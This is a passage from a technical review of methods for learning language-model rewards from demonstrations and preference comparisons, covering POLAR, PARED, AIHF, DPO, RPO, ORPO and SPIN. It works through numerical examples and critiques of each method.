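The second stage introduces human judgments by having annotators rank three responses to a prompt. The best response becomes the reference, and the network learns to score the second above the third. During reinforcement learning, the reference is a strong model's answer to the same prompt. The reward model therefore takes a demonstration as input every time it scores a response, and demonstrations may also shape its weights.

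On science and engineering questions, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR model predicted human preferences with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 54.8% for the best existing reward model. But POLAR differs from ordinary reward models in both its pretraining and its use of a reference. To separate the effects of these differences, Dou and colleagues trained two controls on the same 150,000 labelled examples. Both started from an ordinary language model, but only one received references.

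| Reward model | Preference accuracy, 1.8B | Policy's score, 1.8B | Preference accuracy, 7B | Policy's score, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference, no POLAR pretraining | 63.3 | 57.6 | 70.8 | 59.7 |
| Reference, no POLAR pretraining | 72.6 | 59.5 | 76.5 | 60.8 |
| Reference and POLAR pretraining | 74.0 | 62.6 | 76.3 | 63.2 |

The reference accounts for most of the gain in preference accuracy, and at 7 billion parameters pretraining adds nothing to that gain. On the science and engineering questions, the control without pretraining already reached 77.4%. The policy's average score over 20 benchmarks was 56.5 before reinforcement learning, and pretraining the reward model improved the score after reinforcement learning by 2 to 3 points. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning leads the policy to write unusual responses, and a network trained on text from 184 models scores these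 more sensibly, an advantage the preference test doesn't fully measure.

Dou and colleagues ran this control with only one policy, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, and 78 of the 184 text sources were checkpoints of the base model in the same family. The first stage may have helped partly because so much of its training text came from models closely related to that policy. POLAR beat existing reward models with policies from the Llama and Qwen families, but those tests don't isolate the effect of the pretraining.

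Dou and colleagues also don't measure how many comparisons the first stage saves, because all their models used the same 150,000 examples. They say other reward models need tens of millions, and list Skywork-Reward-8B at 40 million, but elsewhere they describe its training set as 80,000 curated pairs, which is fewer than POLAR used. The first stage took 912 GPUs about 175 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model, roughly 20,000 times the computation of the fine-tuning.

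More computation reliably improves the first stage. In models of up to a billion parameters, ten times the computation lowered the loss by about 8%, but this loss measures how well a model recognises which texts share a source, not how accurately it predicts preferences. The 1.8- and 7-billion-parameter models had similar preference accuracy, even though policies trained with the larger one were usually better.

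Using a reference also makes it harder to reward a policy for surpassing the demonstrator. In fine-tuning, the reference is always the best of the three responses, so the training data has no examples of a response that should outscore the reference. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Repeating the reference answer word for word scores 0.69, and a close paraphrase scores −1.34. A correct answer that spells out the word first scores −6.48, and a short wrong answer scores −9.52. The order is reasonable, but much of the score depends on resemblance to the reference.

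### Rewards learned from demonstrations alone

A reward model trained only on demonstrations could also serve as the checkpoint. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one with the sampling form of IRL, which alternates reward and policy updates, and adds a KL penalty towards a reference policy. The reward model and the policy have separate weights, whereas the related method SPIN trains only a policy.

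They applied this to a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on chat data. The resulting policies compared favourably with SFT and SPIN, which also use only demonstrations. They also tested the reward models on held-out comparisons and a public benchmark, and report that the rewards generalise well. This suggests that a network can learn something about how raters rank responses from demonstrations alone.

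The choice of reference policy limits how much of the demonstrators' ranking the checkpoint contains. If the model can score each response independently, the reward that best explains the demonstrations is the one that automatic labels produce, except that the reference policy replaces the policy that supplied the samples. This reward is therefore the same for every response if the reference is an SFT model that matches the experts perfectly. Real SFT models match them imperfectly, so the reward captures what SFT failed to learn. To get a checkpoint that contains the demonstrators' whole ranking, one can use a less trained reference or add log π_ref(y) back to the score, much as AILP does.

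In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) learn a much smaller reward called PARED. It describes each response by eight features, including its length, its topics, and another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. They train a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their products to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's samples. In the main experiments, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and they learned a separate reward for each audience.

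Trained on 3,200 demonstrations, the reward model ranked a held-out demonstration above a policy response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. It was much less useful for choosing among responses from the same policy. A judge preferred its pick from 16 responses to a random alternative in 58% of the cases that weren't ties. The 16 responses were often similar, which explains some of the gap. The task is also harder, because features that distinguish a demonstrator from a policy may vary little among that policy's responses.

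PARED did better as a training signal. Wiliński and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,000 demonstrations, and a judge preferred its answers to the original model's 79% of the time. Reinforcement learning with PARED, which kept updating the reward on the policy's latest responses, raised this to 86%. When the reward was instead the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, the figure fell to 74%, so the improvement didn't come just from maximising those ratings. With 500 demonstrations, fine-tuning alone reached 58%, and adding PARED raised this to 66%.

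These results show that demonstrations contain useful information that SFT alone doesn't capture. They are weaker evidence of what can be learned from demonstrations alone, since the model that rates helpfulness and harmlessness was itself already trained. PARED also can't initialise a neural reward model directly, because its regression has no weights to transfer. Its scores could label pairs of policy responses for step 3, but Wiliński and colleagues didn't try this.

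### Choosing between starting points

None of these studies trains reward models from all four starting points (a pretrained model, an SFT model, ranked public data and demonstration contrasts) on the same comparisons. Only Askell and colleagues do so for both demonstration contrasts and ranked public data. WorldPM and POLAR each have a control that starts from an ordinary language model. Dou and colleagues compare POLAR with a finished WorldPM reward model, but the two differ in size, labelled data and use of a reference. Neither *From Demonstrations to Rewards* nor the PARED study continues training its reward on comparisons, so it is unknown how many comparisons starting from either reward would save.

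For a developer with a few thousand comparisons and a model of several billion parameters, the evidence best supports starting from a checkpoint trained on ranked public data. The WorldPM results suggest that the choice of checkpoint matters much less with hundreds of thousands of comparisons, at least for accuracy on comparisons. Two of POLAR's reward models were equally accurate but produced policies of different quality, which is a reason to also test the candidate checkpoints by training a policy.

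## Fitting one reward to both sources at once

When a reward model starts from a checkpoint trained on demonstrations, later training on comparisons can overwrite what it learned from them. Brown, Ek and Mullins add that a sequential combination may never use some of the information in the demonstrations, for instance if the policy explores too little during the first stage. A joint objective includes a term for each source in the loss throughout training, so the demonstrations keep influencing the reward while the comparisons refine it.

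*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposes such an objective, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), for language models and simulated robots.

### The joint objective

AIHF looks for the reward R that maximises

L(R) = w · [sum over demonstrations of log π_R(y | x)] + [sum over comparisons of log σ(R(x, winner) − R(x, loser))]

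Here π_R is the optimal policy for R under the RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus the penalty λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The problem has two levels. The upper level chooses a reward R, and the lower level finds the best policy for R. The comparison term depends only on the scores R gives to two responses, but the demonstration term depends on the policy because it measures how likely a policy trained on R would be to write what the expert wrote.

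The lower level has the exact solution given earlier for RLHF, π_R(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / λ) / Z(x). With a uniform reference policy and λ = 1, this is the maximum entropy model. If w = 1 as well, L(R) is the log-probability of the whole dataset under a single reward, assuming everyone chose independently.

The logarithms are essential because, as Lambert points out, maximising the average probability of the observed choices is a different problem from maximising their average log-probability. If eight of ten raters prefer B to A, the average probability is highest when the model gives B a 100% chance of being preferred, while the average log-probability is highest at 80%.

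When w = 0, the upper-level objective no longer depends on the policy and is just the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A developer can then finish fitting the reward before training any policy on it. These two steps are the second and third stages of RLHF. If π_ref is an SFT model, the demonstrations are also used as usual, to train that model in the first stage.

In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose π_ref is uniform and λ = 1. Let s be B's share of the probability on A and B. The nine demonstrations of A and B contribute w · (6 log(1 − s) + 3 log s), and the ten comparisons contribute 8 log s + 2 log(1 − s). Their sum is highest at

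s = (3w + 8) / (9w + 10)

Each demonstration of A or B thus counts as w votes in choosing between the two. At w = 1, B gets 11 of the 19 votes, or 58%. C's probability is 0.1, its share of the demonstrations. The fitted rewards are 0 for A, 0.32 for B and −1.33 for C.

Any positive w fixes C's probability at 0.1, because none of the comparisons involve C. With a tiny w, though, gradient training would take a long time to reach that value.

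### How each source moves the reward

Problems with two levels are usually expensive to optimise, because changing the upper level also changes the solution of the lower one. Tracking that change often requires second derivatives. AIHF avoids this because its lower level has an exact solution. Substituting the solution into the demonstration term gives

log π_R(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + R(x, y) / λ − log Z(x)

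The first part doesn't depend on R. The gradient of log Z(x) is an average over the policy's responses, so each demonstration contributes

(1/λ) · [∇R(x, y) − average of ∇R(x, y′) over responses y′ from π_R]

where ∇R is the direction in which to change the reward model's weights to raise a score fastest. As in the sampling form of IRL, a step along this gradient raises the demonstration's score and lowers those of the policy's responses. The two effects cancel on average once the policy writes each response as often as the experts do.

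The table shows the total push on each score in the example at w = 1, first with all rewards at 0 and then at the joint solution.

| Rewards | Source | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | Demonstrations | +2.67 | −0.33 | −2.33 |
| All 0 | Comparisons | −3.00 | +3.00 | 0 |
| Joint solution | Demonstrations | +2.21 | −2.21 | 0 |
| Joint solution | Comparisons | −2.21 | +2.21 | 0 |

At the solution, the experts' demonstrations still push A's reward up, against an equal push from the raters' comparisons to raise B's. The fitted reward is a compromise that matches neither group's choices.

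Li and colleagues include the factor 1/λ in their appendix but omit it from the main text and from the update rule in their algorithm. The omission makes no difference at λ = 1, but at λ = 0.1 it gives the demonstrations a tenth of the weight that the stated objective requires. In the example with w = 1 and λ = 0.1, the objective gives B 37% of the probability on A and B, but the printed update gives it 65%, which wrongly ranks B above A. Dividing the demonstration part of the update by λ corrects this.

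The same factor shows that λ in AIHF sets the demonstrators' rationality coefficient, which is 1/λ, as well as the strength of the KL penalty. The raters' coefficient stays at 1. A developer who lowers λ to let the policy move further therefore also assumes that the demonstrators are more reliable.

### The algorithm

Finding the optimal policy for every candidate reward would be far too slow. AIHF instead alternates between partial improvements to the policy and to the reward:

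1. Improve the policy on the current reward with a reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Draw a demonstration, and sample a response from the improved policy.
3. Draw a comparison from the dataset.
4. Update the reward model's weights in the direction w · [∇R(demonstration) − ∇R(policy's response)] + (1 − σ(R(winner) − R(loser))) · [∇R(winner) − ∇R(loser)].
5. Repeat from step 1.

The comparison part of step 4 fades once the reward model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. The demonstration part keeps strength w, however large the gap between the scores, until the policy learns to write what the experts write. Step 1 must therefore keep the policy up to date with the reward.

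Any reinforcement learning algorithm can carry out step 1. Li and colleagues suggest proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common choice for language models, but they couldn't run it on a 7-billion-parameter model with their eight 40-gigabyte GPUs. Instead, they sampled several responses to each prompt, scored them with the current reward, and trained the policy to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. In the robot tasks, each policy step consisted of 5,000 steps of another standard algorithm.

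AIHF takes more compute than RLHF because the policy must keep generating text while the reward model trains. In RLHF, a developer can fit the reward model once, test it, and reuse it for several policies. In AIHF, a developer who changes w has to retrain the policy as well as the reward model.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues prove that the alternating updates converge. They fix the number of iterations K in advance and make the reward update's step size proportional to 1/√K. Two quantities, averaged over the run, then shrink at least as fast as 1/√K: the largest gap between the log-probabilities of the current policy and those of the optimal policy for the current reward, and the squared size of the gradient of L.

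This means that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the reward model's weights no longer improve the fit, and that the policy keeps up with the reward as it changes. In the running example, any stationary point is the best fit, because L has a single peak when each response has its own free score. With a neural reward model, the algorithm may approach a stationary point that isn't the best fit. Even the best fit could be a poor reward, since the theorem concerns only how well R explains the data.

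The assumptions are also demanding:

- The reward model's gradients must be bounded and change smoothly with its weights.
- The proof uses an exact policy improvement at every state, which PPO only approximates.
- The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. Text generation violates this if each token is an action, because the text only gets longer. Treating the whole response as one action and drawing prompts at random avoids the problem.
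- The bound on the gradient contains a constant that grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs. For 100-token responses from a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's, that factor alone exceeds 10^255.

For language models, the theorem is best read as evidence that the alternating scheme is sound in principle, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how long to train.

### Replacing the likelihood with demonstration contrasts

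Many implementations would not use the demonstration term in this form. In their tutorial, Zeng and colleagues rewrite it as a contest in which the reward model tries to widen the gap R(demonstration) − R(policy's response) and the policy tries to close it. If the policy stands still while the reward model trains, nothing limits the gap, because multiplying every reward by ten makes it ten times larger. They therefore replace the gap with its log-sigmoid:

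log σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), where y is a demonstration and y′ is a response from the current policy

This can't exceed zero. It is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss on a demonstration contrast, so a developer can mix the demonstration pairs with the preference comparisons and train on both with the same code. Zeng and colleagues note that the demonstration always counts as the winner, which they consider reasonable when the expert data are high quality.

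*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) uses a pairwise loss on hospital patient data for another reason. Raising the likelihood of good trajectories and lowering that of bad ones as separate goals requires a weight to balance them, and the two goals can trade off unpredictably. A pairwise loss has a single interpretation, the probability that the good trajectory is preferred to the bad one. The bad trajectories come from patients who went into shock or deteriorated towards it, so their labels don't become less reliable as a policy improves, unlike comparisons against policy samples.

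The substitution also changes the reward. The new gradient points in the same direction as before, but its size is multiplied by the reward model's probability that the policy's response wins. If the policy is fixed and the reward model can give each response any score, the result is the log ratio log(p(y) / π(y)) found earlier for automatic labels, where p(y) is the fraction of expert responses that are y.

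*Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) proves a similar result for a scorer that must pick the true outcome from a set of candidates. The ideal score is the log ratio of the outcome's true probability to its probability in the pool of alternatives, plus a constant. LEOPARD's loss has the same form, with the agent's past trajectories as the pool, so the learned reward should also depend on which policies produced those trajectories.

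AIHF updates the policy along with the reward, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose a developer in the running example has only the demonstrations, starts from a uniform policy, and fits both the reward and the policy completely in every round. The first reward makes the policy match the experts. Because the policy now matches them, the next reward is flat, as with automatic labels. The policy then returns to uniform, and the cycle repeats forever.

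Small alternating updates avoid this cycle, but settle on a different answer from the likelihood's. At the point where they stop, the policy is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(λ/(1+λ)) · p(y)^(1/(1+λ))

The policy lies between the reference and the experts, while maximizing the true likelihood would make it match the experts exactly. The next table gives both versions for the running example, with a uniform reference, λ = 1 and w = 1.

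| Data | Demonstration term | Probabilities of A, B, C | R(A) | R(B) | R(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Likelihood | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 | −0.69 | −1.79 |
| Demonstrations | Contrasts | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.90 |
| Both sources | Likelihood | 0.38, 0.52, 0.10 | 0 | 0.32 | −1.33 |
| Both sources | Contrasts | 0.31, 0.51, 0.18 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.51 |

When the reward is fitted to demonstrations alone, using contrasts halves every reward gap. When it is fitted to both sources, contrasts give the raters more influence over A and B and leave C with almost twice the probability. The same w therefore has a different effect under the two losses. The difference shrinks as λ falls, because at λ = 0.1 the policy is already 91% of the way to the experts on a log scale.

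The AIHF reward model that Zeng and colleagues evaluate is even further from the joint likelihood, because they took the losing responses from the initial SFT model instead of from a policy that improves during training. Its results are evidence for mixing demonstration contrasts with comparisons, rather than for the two-level objective.

### Sequential training as a sum of rewards

Li and colleagues also explain how the joint fit differs from the usual pipeline. The SFT policy reproduces the experts' shares, so it corresponds to the maximum-entropy reward fitted to the demonstrations, R_D. The comparisons give a second reward, R_P. Training the SFT policy on R_P with λ = 1 multiplies its probabilities by exp(R_P), so the final policy satisfies

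π(y) ∝ exp(R_D(y) + R_P(y))

Sequential training therefore adds a reward fitted only to the demonstrations to one fitted only to the comparisons. In the running example, B's reward minus A's is −0.69 in the first and 1.39 in the second. These differences sum to 0.69, which gives B two thirds of the combined probability of A and B, compared with 11/19 in the joint fit.

Adding the rewards is strange if both are estimates of the same quantity. Suppose the experts had also favoured B by four to one. The joint fit would keep B at 80%, because the two sources agree on that figure. Sequential training would multiply the two sets of odds to get 16 to 1, which gives B 94%.

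If the policy should reproduce the choice probabilities implied by one underlying reward, 94% is too high. But people usually train a policy on comparisons because they want it to do better than the demonstrators, and writing the better response more often serves that aim well.

### When joint fitting is more robust

The sum doesn't account for how much data each source provided. R_D and R_P depend on the proportions in each dataset, so eight wins in ten comparisons count as much as 800 in 1,000. The joint fit counts every choice, which Li and colleagues argue makes it more robust when one dataset is much smaller than the other.

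In one example, two responses are equally good. A hundred demonstrations split 50 to 50, but ten comparisons happen to split 6 to 4. Sequential training gives the response that won six comparisons a probability of 60%, while the joint fit gives it 56/110, or 51%. Swapping the sizes and splits of the two datasets produces the same two results.

They support this with a variance calculation. With two responses and w = 1, the joint fit pools the choices, so it has the variance of a single sample of 110. Its standard error is about 5 percentage points in this example. By my calculation, sequential training has a standard error of roughly 17 points, because all the noise in the ten comparisons carries over into the sum. Li and colleagues extend the idea to more responses by writing the joint policy as a weighted average of the policies from each source. That formula is exact for two responses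 but generally approximate for three or more, because the weights depend on the fitted probabilities.

The following table shows how B's share of the probability on A and B changes when one source grows a hundredfold and its proportions stay the same. All figures use w = 1 and λ = 1.

| Demonstrations | Comparisons | Joint, uniform reference | Joint, SFT reference | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
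| 10 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

With a uniform reference, the argument holds: the joint fit follows whichever source has more data, and the sequential result does not change. The column for an SFT reference supports the argument less well, because the demonstrations affect the policy twice, once through the likelihood and once through π_ref. With 1,000 comparisons, the reward is close to the raters' 1.39, but the policy still combines it with an SFT model that favours A by two to one, so the joint fit gives almost the same policy as sequential training.

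This matters because Li and colleagues start their language-model runs from SFT models, and their algorithm uses the starting policy as the reference. In that setting, joint fitting protects against noise in a small set of comparisons, but not against a poor SFT model. In the general form of their derivation, the comparison likelihood also includes π_ref, and it reduces to Bradley-Terry only when π_ref is uniform. Keeping the general form restores 0.58 and 0.80, but it assumes that raters tend to prefer responses that the reference policy already produces often, which seems hard to justify.

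The robustness also depends on summing the log-likelihoods, as the objective above does. Li and colleagues sum them in their analysis, but their general formulation averages over each dataset, and their algorithm draws one demonstration and one comparison per step. With averages and a fixed weight, a hundredfold increase in comparisons leaves B's share at 11/19. To get the behaviour in the table, a developer has to multiply the weight on the averaged demonstration term by the ratio of demonstrations to comparisons.

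A developer who uses sequential training can also move away from two thirds by tuning λ. Setting λ to 1.37 would reproduce the joint fit's 58%, and setting it to 0.67 would give 80%. Li and colleagues' analysis rules this out by scaling both rewards with the same λ, whereas in practice people fit the reward model first and tune λ afterwards. The joint fit's one remaining advantage is that it can rely on demonstrations for prompts that have many of them and on comparisons elsewhere, while a single λ applies to every prompt.

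Li and colleagues' largest example is less informative than it looks. It has 50 responses, and the demonstrations omit the last few. SFT gives the omitted responses zero probability, which no reward can raise, so the sequential policy never writes them. The joint policy comes close to the true probabilities. But the example has 2,000 demonstrations and 245,000 comparisons (200 for each of the 1,225 pairs), and the comparisons alone would have done about as well. And a real language model gives every response some probability, so training on comparisons can still raise the probability of a response that no expert wrote.

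### One reward behind both kinds of choice

The robustness argument assumes that demonstrators and raters follow the same reward. The variance calculation, for example, gives both sources the same true probability of choosing each response, so any error comes from chance. Pooling the data is clearly right in that case.

If the two groups follow different rewards, more data doesn't help. With 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons in the original proportions, the joint fit still gives B a probability of 11/19. The estimate is very precise, but it matches neither the experts, who write B in a third of their choices between A and B, nor the raters, who prefer B 80% of the time.

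Following the larger dataset can then be a mistake. Suppose the raters are right that B is better and the experts share a habit of writing A. At w = 1, doubling the demonstrations from 10 to 20 makes A and B tie, and adding more puts A first, even though the raters' evidence hasn't changed. Sequential training, which ignores the amount of data, would still rank B first.

The sources can also imply different rewards even when experts and raters agree completely. AIHF derives the comparison model from the demonstration model by assuming that removing options doesn't change the relative odds of those that remain. Suppose experts consider two ideas equally good and choose each half the time, but the first idea has two equally good wordings and the second has only one. Each wording of the first idea appears in a quarter of the demonstrations, and the second idea's only wording appears in half.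 The demonstration likelihood therefore gives the second idea's wording a reward 0.69 higher than either wording of the first, although raters comparing any two of these texts would be indifferent. Since most good answers can be worded in many ways, demonstrations of text probably contain a good deal of this distortion.

Li and colleagues' experiments are a weak test of the assumption that both sources reflect the same reward. In their smaller language-model runs, the demonstrations were winning responses from the comparison dataset, so both sources reflected the same raters' judgments. A developer who gets demonstrations from specialists and comparisons from a crowd has much less reason to expect a shared reward.

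## Adding a demonstration term to direct preference training

AIHF trains two networks and has to generate text throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training. It trains the policy with a single loss, and a developer can easily add a demonstration term to that loss.

### DPO and its implicit reward

RLHF's best policy for a reward R has the exact solution given earlier, π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / λ) / Z(x). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward instead:

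R(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x)

The first part is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely than they were under the reference policy. The second part is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from another. The DPO loss for one comparison is therefore

−log σ(λ log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − λ log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser)))

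Each update raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The strength of the update is λ times the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the loser being preferred. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model could degenerate.

The DPO paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, the implicit form can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt that comparisons can't determine anyway. In the paper's experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO.

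In the running example, with the SFT model as the reference and λ = 1, B wins eight of ten comparisons with A. This gives an implicit reward gap of 1.39, which makes B twice as likely as A, as in RLHF. The loss has no term for C, so it doesn't determine C's probability.

### From a joint objective to a policy loss

Li and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both show that the same substitution works for AIHF. They replace the reward in the comparison term with the implicit reward, and search over policies instead of rewards. For a demonstration y and a comparison, the loss becomes

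−w · log π(y | x) − log σ(λ log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − λ log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser)))

The first term is the SFT loss and the second is the DPO loss. As in ordinary SFT, computing them doesn't require summing over all possible responses.

If the policy can give each response any probability, this loss has the same solution as the joint objective. In the example with an SFT reference and w = 1, B again gets 49% of the combined probability of A and B. A real network behaves differently under the two methods. AIHF's policy also learns from scores for its own new responses, whereas the combined loss trains only on responses in the dataset.

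In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) call this loss regularised preference optimisation (RPO). They write its weight as w = ηλ and tune η.

### Responses that the data never mention

Zeng and colleagues use a three-response example to show that minimizing the DPO loss doesn't always determine a single policy. The reference policy generates y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never generates y₃. In the only comparison, y₁ is preferred to y₂. The DPO loss is lowest when y₂ has zero probability, however the rest is divided between y₁ and y₃. A policy that generates y₃ 90% of the time and y₁ 10% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always generates y₁. Under RLHF, the policy has to generate y₁, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that generates a response the reference policy never does. Adding an SFT term on y₁ to the DPO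 loss also rules out y₃, since −log π(y₁) is lowest when y₁ has all the probability.

The example makes RLHF look safer than it is. If the reference gives y₃ any probability, as a real language model would, the KL penalty discourages y₃ but doesn't rule it out. That is how C could reach 53% in the running example.

The example also doesn't show how DPO would reach the bad solution. If each response had its own independent score, training would not change y₃'s score, and y₁ would end up with nearly all the probability. The danger arises because responses share weights in a neural network. When the winner and loser have many words in common, lowering the loser's probability can also lower the winner's, and the lost probability has to go to other text.

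### The SFT term as pessimism

Liu and colleagues argue that the SFT term protects against rewards that the comparisons leave uncertain. They derive it from a contest between a policy and an adversary:

1. Propose a policy π.
2. Let the adversary choose the reward R that minimises η · [average R of π's responses − average R of a baseline's responses − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons.
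3. Keep the policy for which this minimum is highest.

The adversary can give a very low reward to a response that appears in no comparison, but giving a low reward to one that raters often preferred would fit the comparisons badly. A policy that relies on responses outside the comparisons therefore does badly in the contest. Reinforcement learning researchers call this principle pessimism.

Under certain conditions, the adversary can move first without changing the result. The optimal policy is then the exact solution above, and the expression in brackets becomes λ log Z(x) − R(x, y₀), where y₀ is a response from the baseline. Substituting the formula for R turns this into −λ log(π(y₀ | x) / π_ref(y₀ | x)). Only the term −λ log π(y₀ | x) depends on the policy, and multiplied by η, it is the SFT loss on the baseline's responses.

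The resulting guarantee compares the learned policy with any target policy that the comparisons cover. To measure coverage, Liu and colleagues take each candidate reward's error in estimating the target's average lead over the baseline and divide it by the candidate's root-mean-square error on the pairs in the dataset. The largest such ratio is the coverage coefficient, which must be finite for the guarantee to apply. It is infinite if some candidate fits every pair perfectly but overrates the baseline relative to the target. The data need to cover only a good target policy, not every response the model could write.

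If the coverage coefficient is finite, the bound on the learned policy's shortfall in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, but its constant grows exponentially with the range of the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 5 and the coverage coefficient is 1, the bound falls below 5, the largest possible shortfall, only after about 30 million comparisons. The proof that the adversary can move first also requires a condition on the set of candidate rewards, which rewards linear in known features satisfy but neural networks generally don't. The theory is therefore a good reason to include the term, but it doesn't guarantee results for a particular language model.

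### Independent demonstrations and reused winners

The demonstrations in the loss can come from a different dataset than the comparisons. In experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, Li and colleagues used 208,000 demonstrations from the dialogue dataset UltraChat and 61,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. Liu and colleagues instead reused the preferred response in each comparison as the demonstration. Rafailov and colleagues had already suggested something similar for DPO, which was to train the reference policy on the preferred responses first when no SFT model is available.

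Reusing winners requires no extra data collection, but it adds no new evidence about the reward. The table shows how the two choices differ in the running example, with an SFT reference, λ = 1 and w = 1.

| Training | A | B | C | Implicit R(B) − R(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| DPO | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| DPO and the experts' demonstrations | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
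| DPO and the winners as demonstrations | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.77 |

The DPO row assumes that training starts from the SFT model and that each response has its own free score, so C stays at 10%. A demonstration term that uses the experts' demonstrations would hold C at 10% from any starting point and pull probability back towards A. Using the winners instead, eight Bs and two As, pushes B higher than DPO alone does. It also eliminates C because C is absent from the comparisons, even though no rater judged it to be bad.

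The pessimism argument supports reusing the winning responses as demonstrations better than it supports adding independent demonstrations. The argument requires a baseline that the comparisons cover, and they always cover the winners. Independent demonstrations often contain behaviour that comparisons between the policy's own samples don't cover. They may still help more, because they contain new evidence, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

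Using preferred responses as demonstrations can also train the policy to write bad answers, because a rater who sees two bad responses still has to pick one. Careful expert answers avoid this problem. The SFT term trains the policy to write the chosen response, whereas the DPO term only makes it more likely relative to the rejected one.

### The falling probability of winners

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can decrease while both become less likely. If the winner's log-probability falls from −100 to −110 and the loser's from −100 to −130, the gap widens by 20, but the policy becomes about 22,000 times less likely to produce the winner.

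Liu and colleagues observed this decline when they trained models based on Mistral and Gemma, two open language models of around 7 billion parameters. With RPO, the winners' log-probability stayed notably higher. A decline isn't always harmful, since the policy may be moving towards better responses that aren't in the dataset. The better test is whether the policy's answers improve:

| Measure | DPO, Mistral | RPO, Mistral | DPO, Gemma | RPO, Gemma |
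|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against each other | 44% | 56% | 46% | 54% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

GPT-4 was the judge throughout. MT-Bench grades conversations, and AlpacaEval 2.0 compares answers with those of another GPT-4 model. The differences all favour RPO but are small. The head-to-head rates are based on 150 prompts per model, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

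Liu and colleagues used η = 0.005, so one wouldn't expect a large effect. For a winner reused as a demonstration, the SFT term's push is stronger than DPO's only when the implicit reward already ranks the pair correctly with more than 99.5% confidence. The comparisons therefore dominate early in training. Later, DPO's push on easy pairs fades, while the SFT term keeps raising the winners' probability.

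### ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, make imitation the main part of the loss and add a mild penalty for the loser. They had trained a 350-million-parameter model on only the winners from a comparison dataset and found that the losers' probability rose as well. Both kinds of response are dialogue, and SFT on one made the other more likely. Their loss for each comparison is

SFT loss on the winner − v · log σ(log odds(winner) − log odds(loser))

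Here odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y)), where P(y) is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. Without this averaging, the odds of a long response would be practically equal to its probability. For example, a 100-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total probability of about 10^−30, and its odds are almost the same. With the average, P(y) is 0.5 and the odds are 1.

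ORPO has no reference policy, so a developer can start from a pretrained model and do SFT and comparison training in a single stage. Its demonstrations are always the winning responses, so it learns from the same comparisons in two ways. Hong and colleagues set v between 0.1 and 0.25. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that CPO also combines an SFT term with a comparison loss that needs no reference policy.

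When Hong and colleagues tested the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 72% of the time after ORPO training, compared with 51% after SFT and DPO. The baselines may have been weak, though. When the researchers trained Llama 2 with SFT and DPO, they could not evaluate its outputs. Their first Mistral model trained with ORPO scored slightly higher than Zephyr β, a publicly released Mistral model trained with SFT and DPO, on AlpacaEval 2.0 (11.3% against 11.0%) but lower on the earlier version (87.9% against 90.6%).

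### SPIN and its combination with DPO

A demonstration contrast can replace the SFT term. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, applies the DPO loss to such contrasts. Each round has three steps:

1. Use the current model, π_t, to write a response to each demonstration's prompt.
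2. Train a new model with the DPO loss, treating the demonstration as the winner, the model's own response as the loser and π_t as the reference.
3. Make the new model the current one and repeat.

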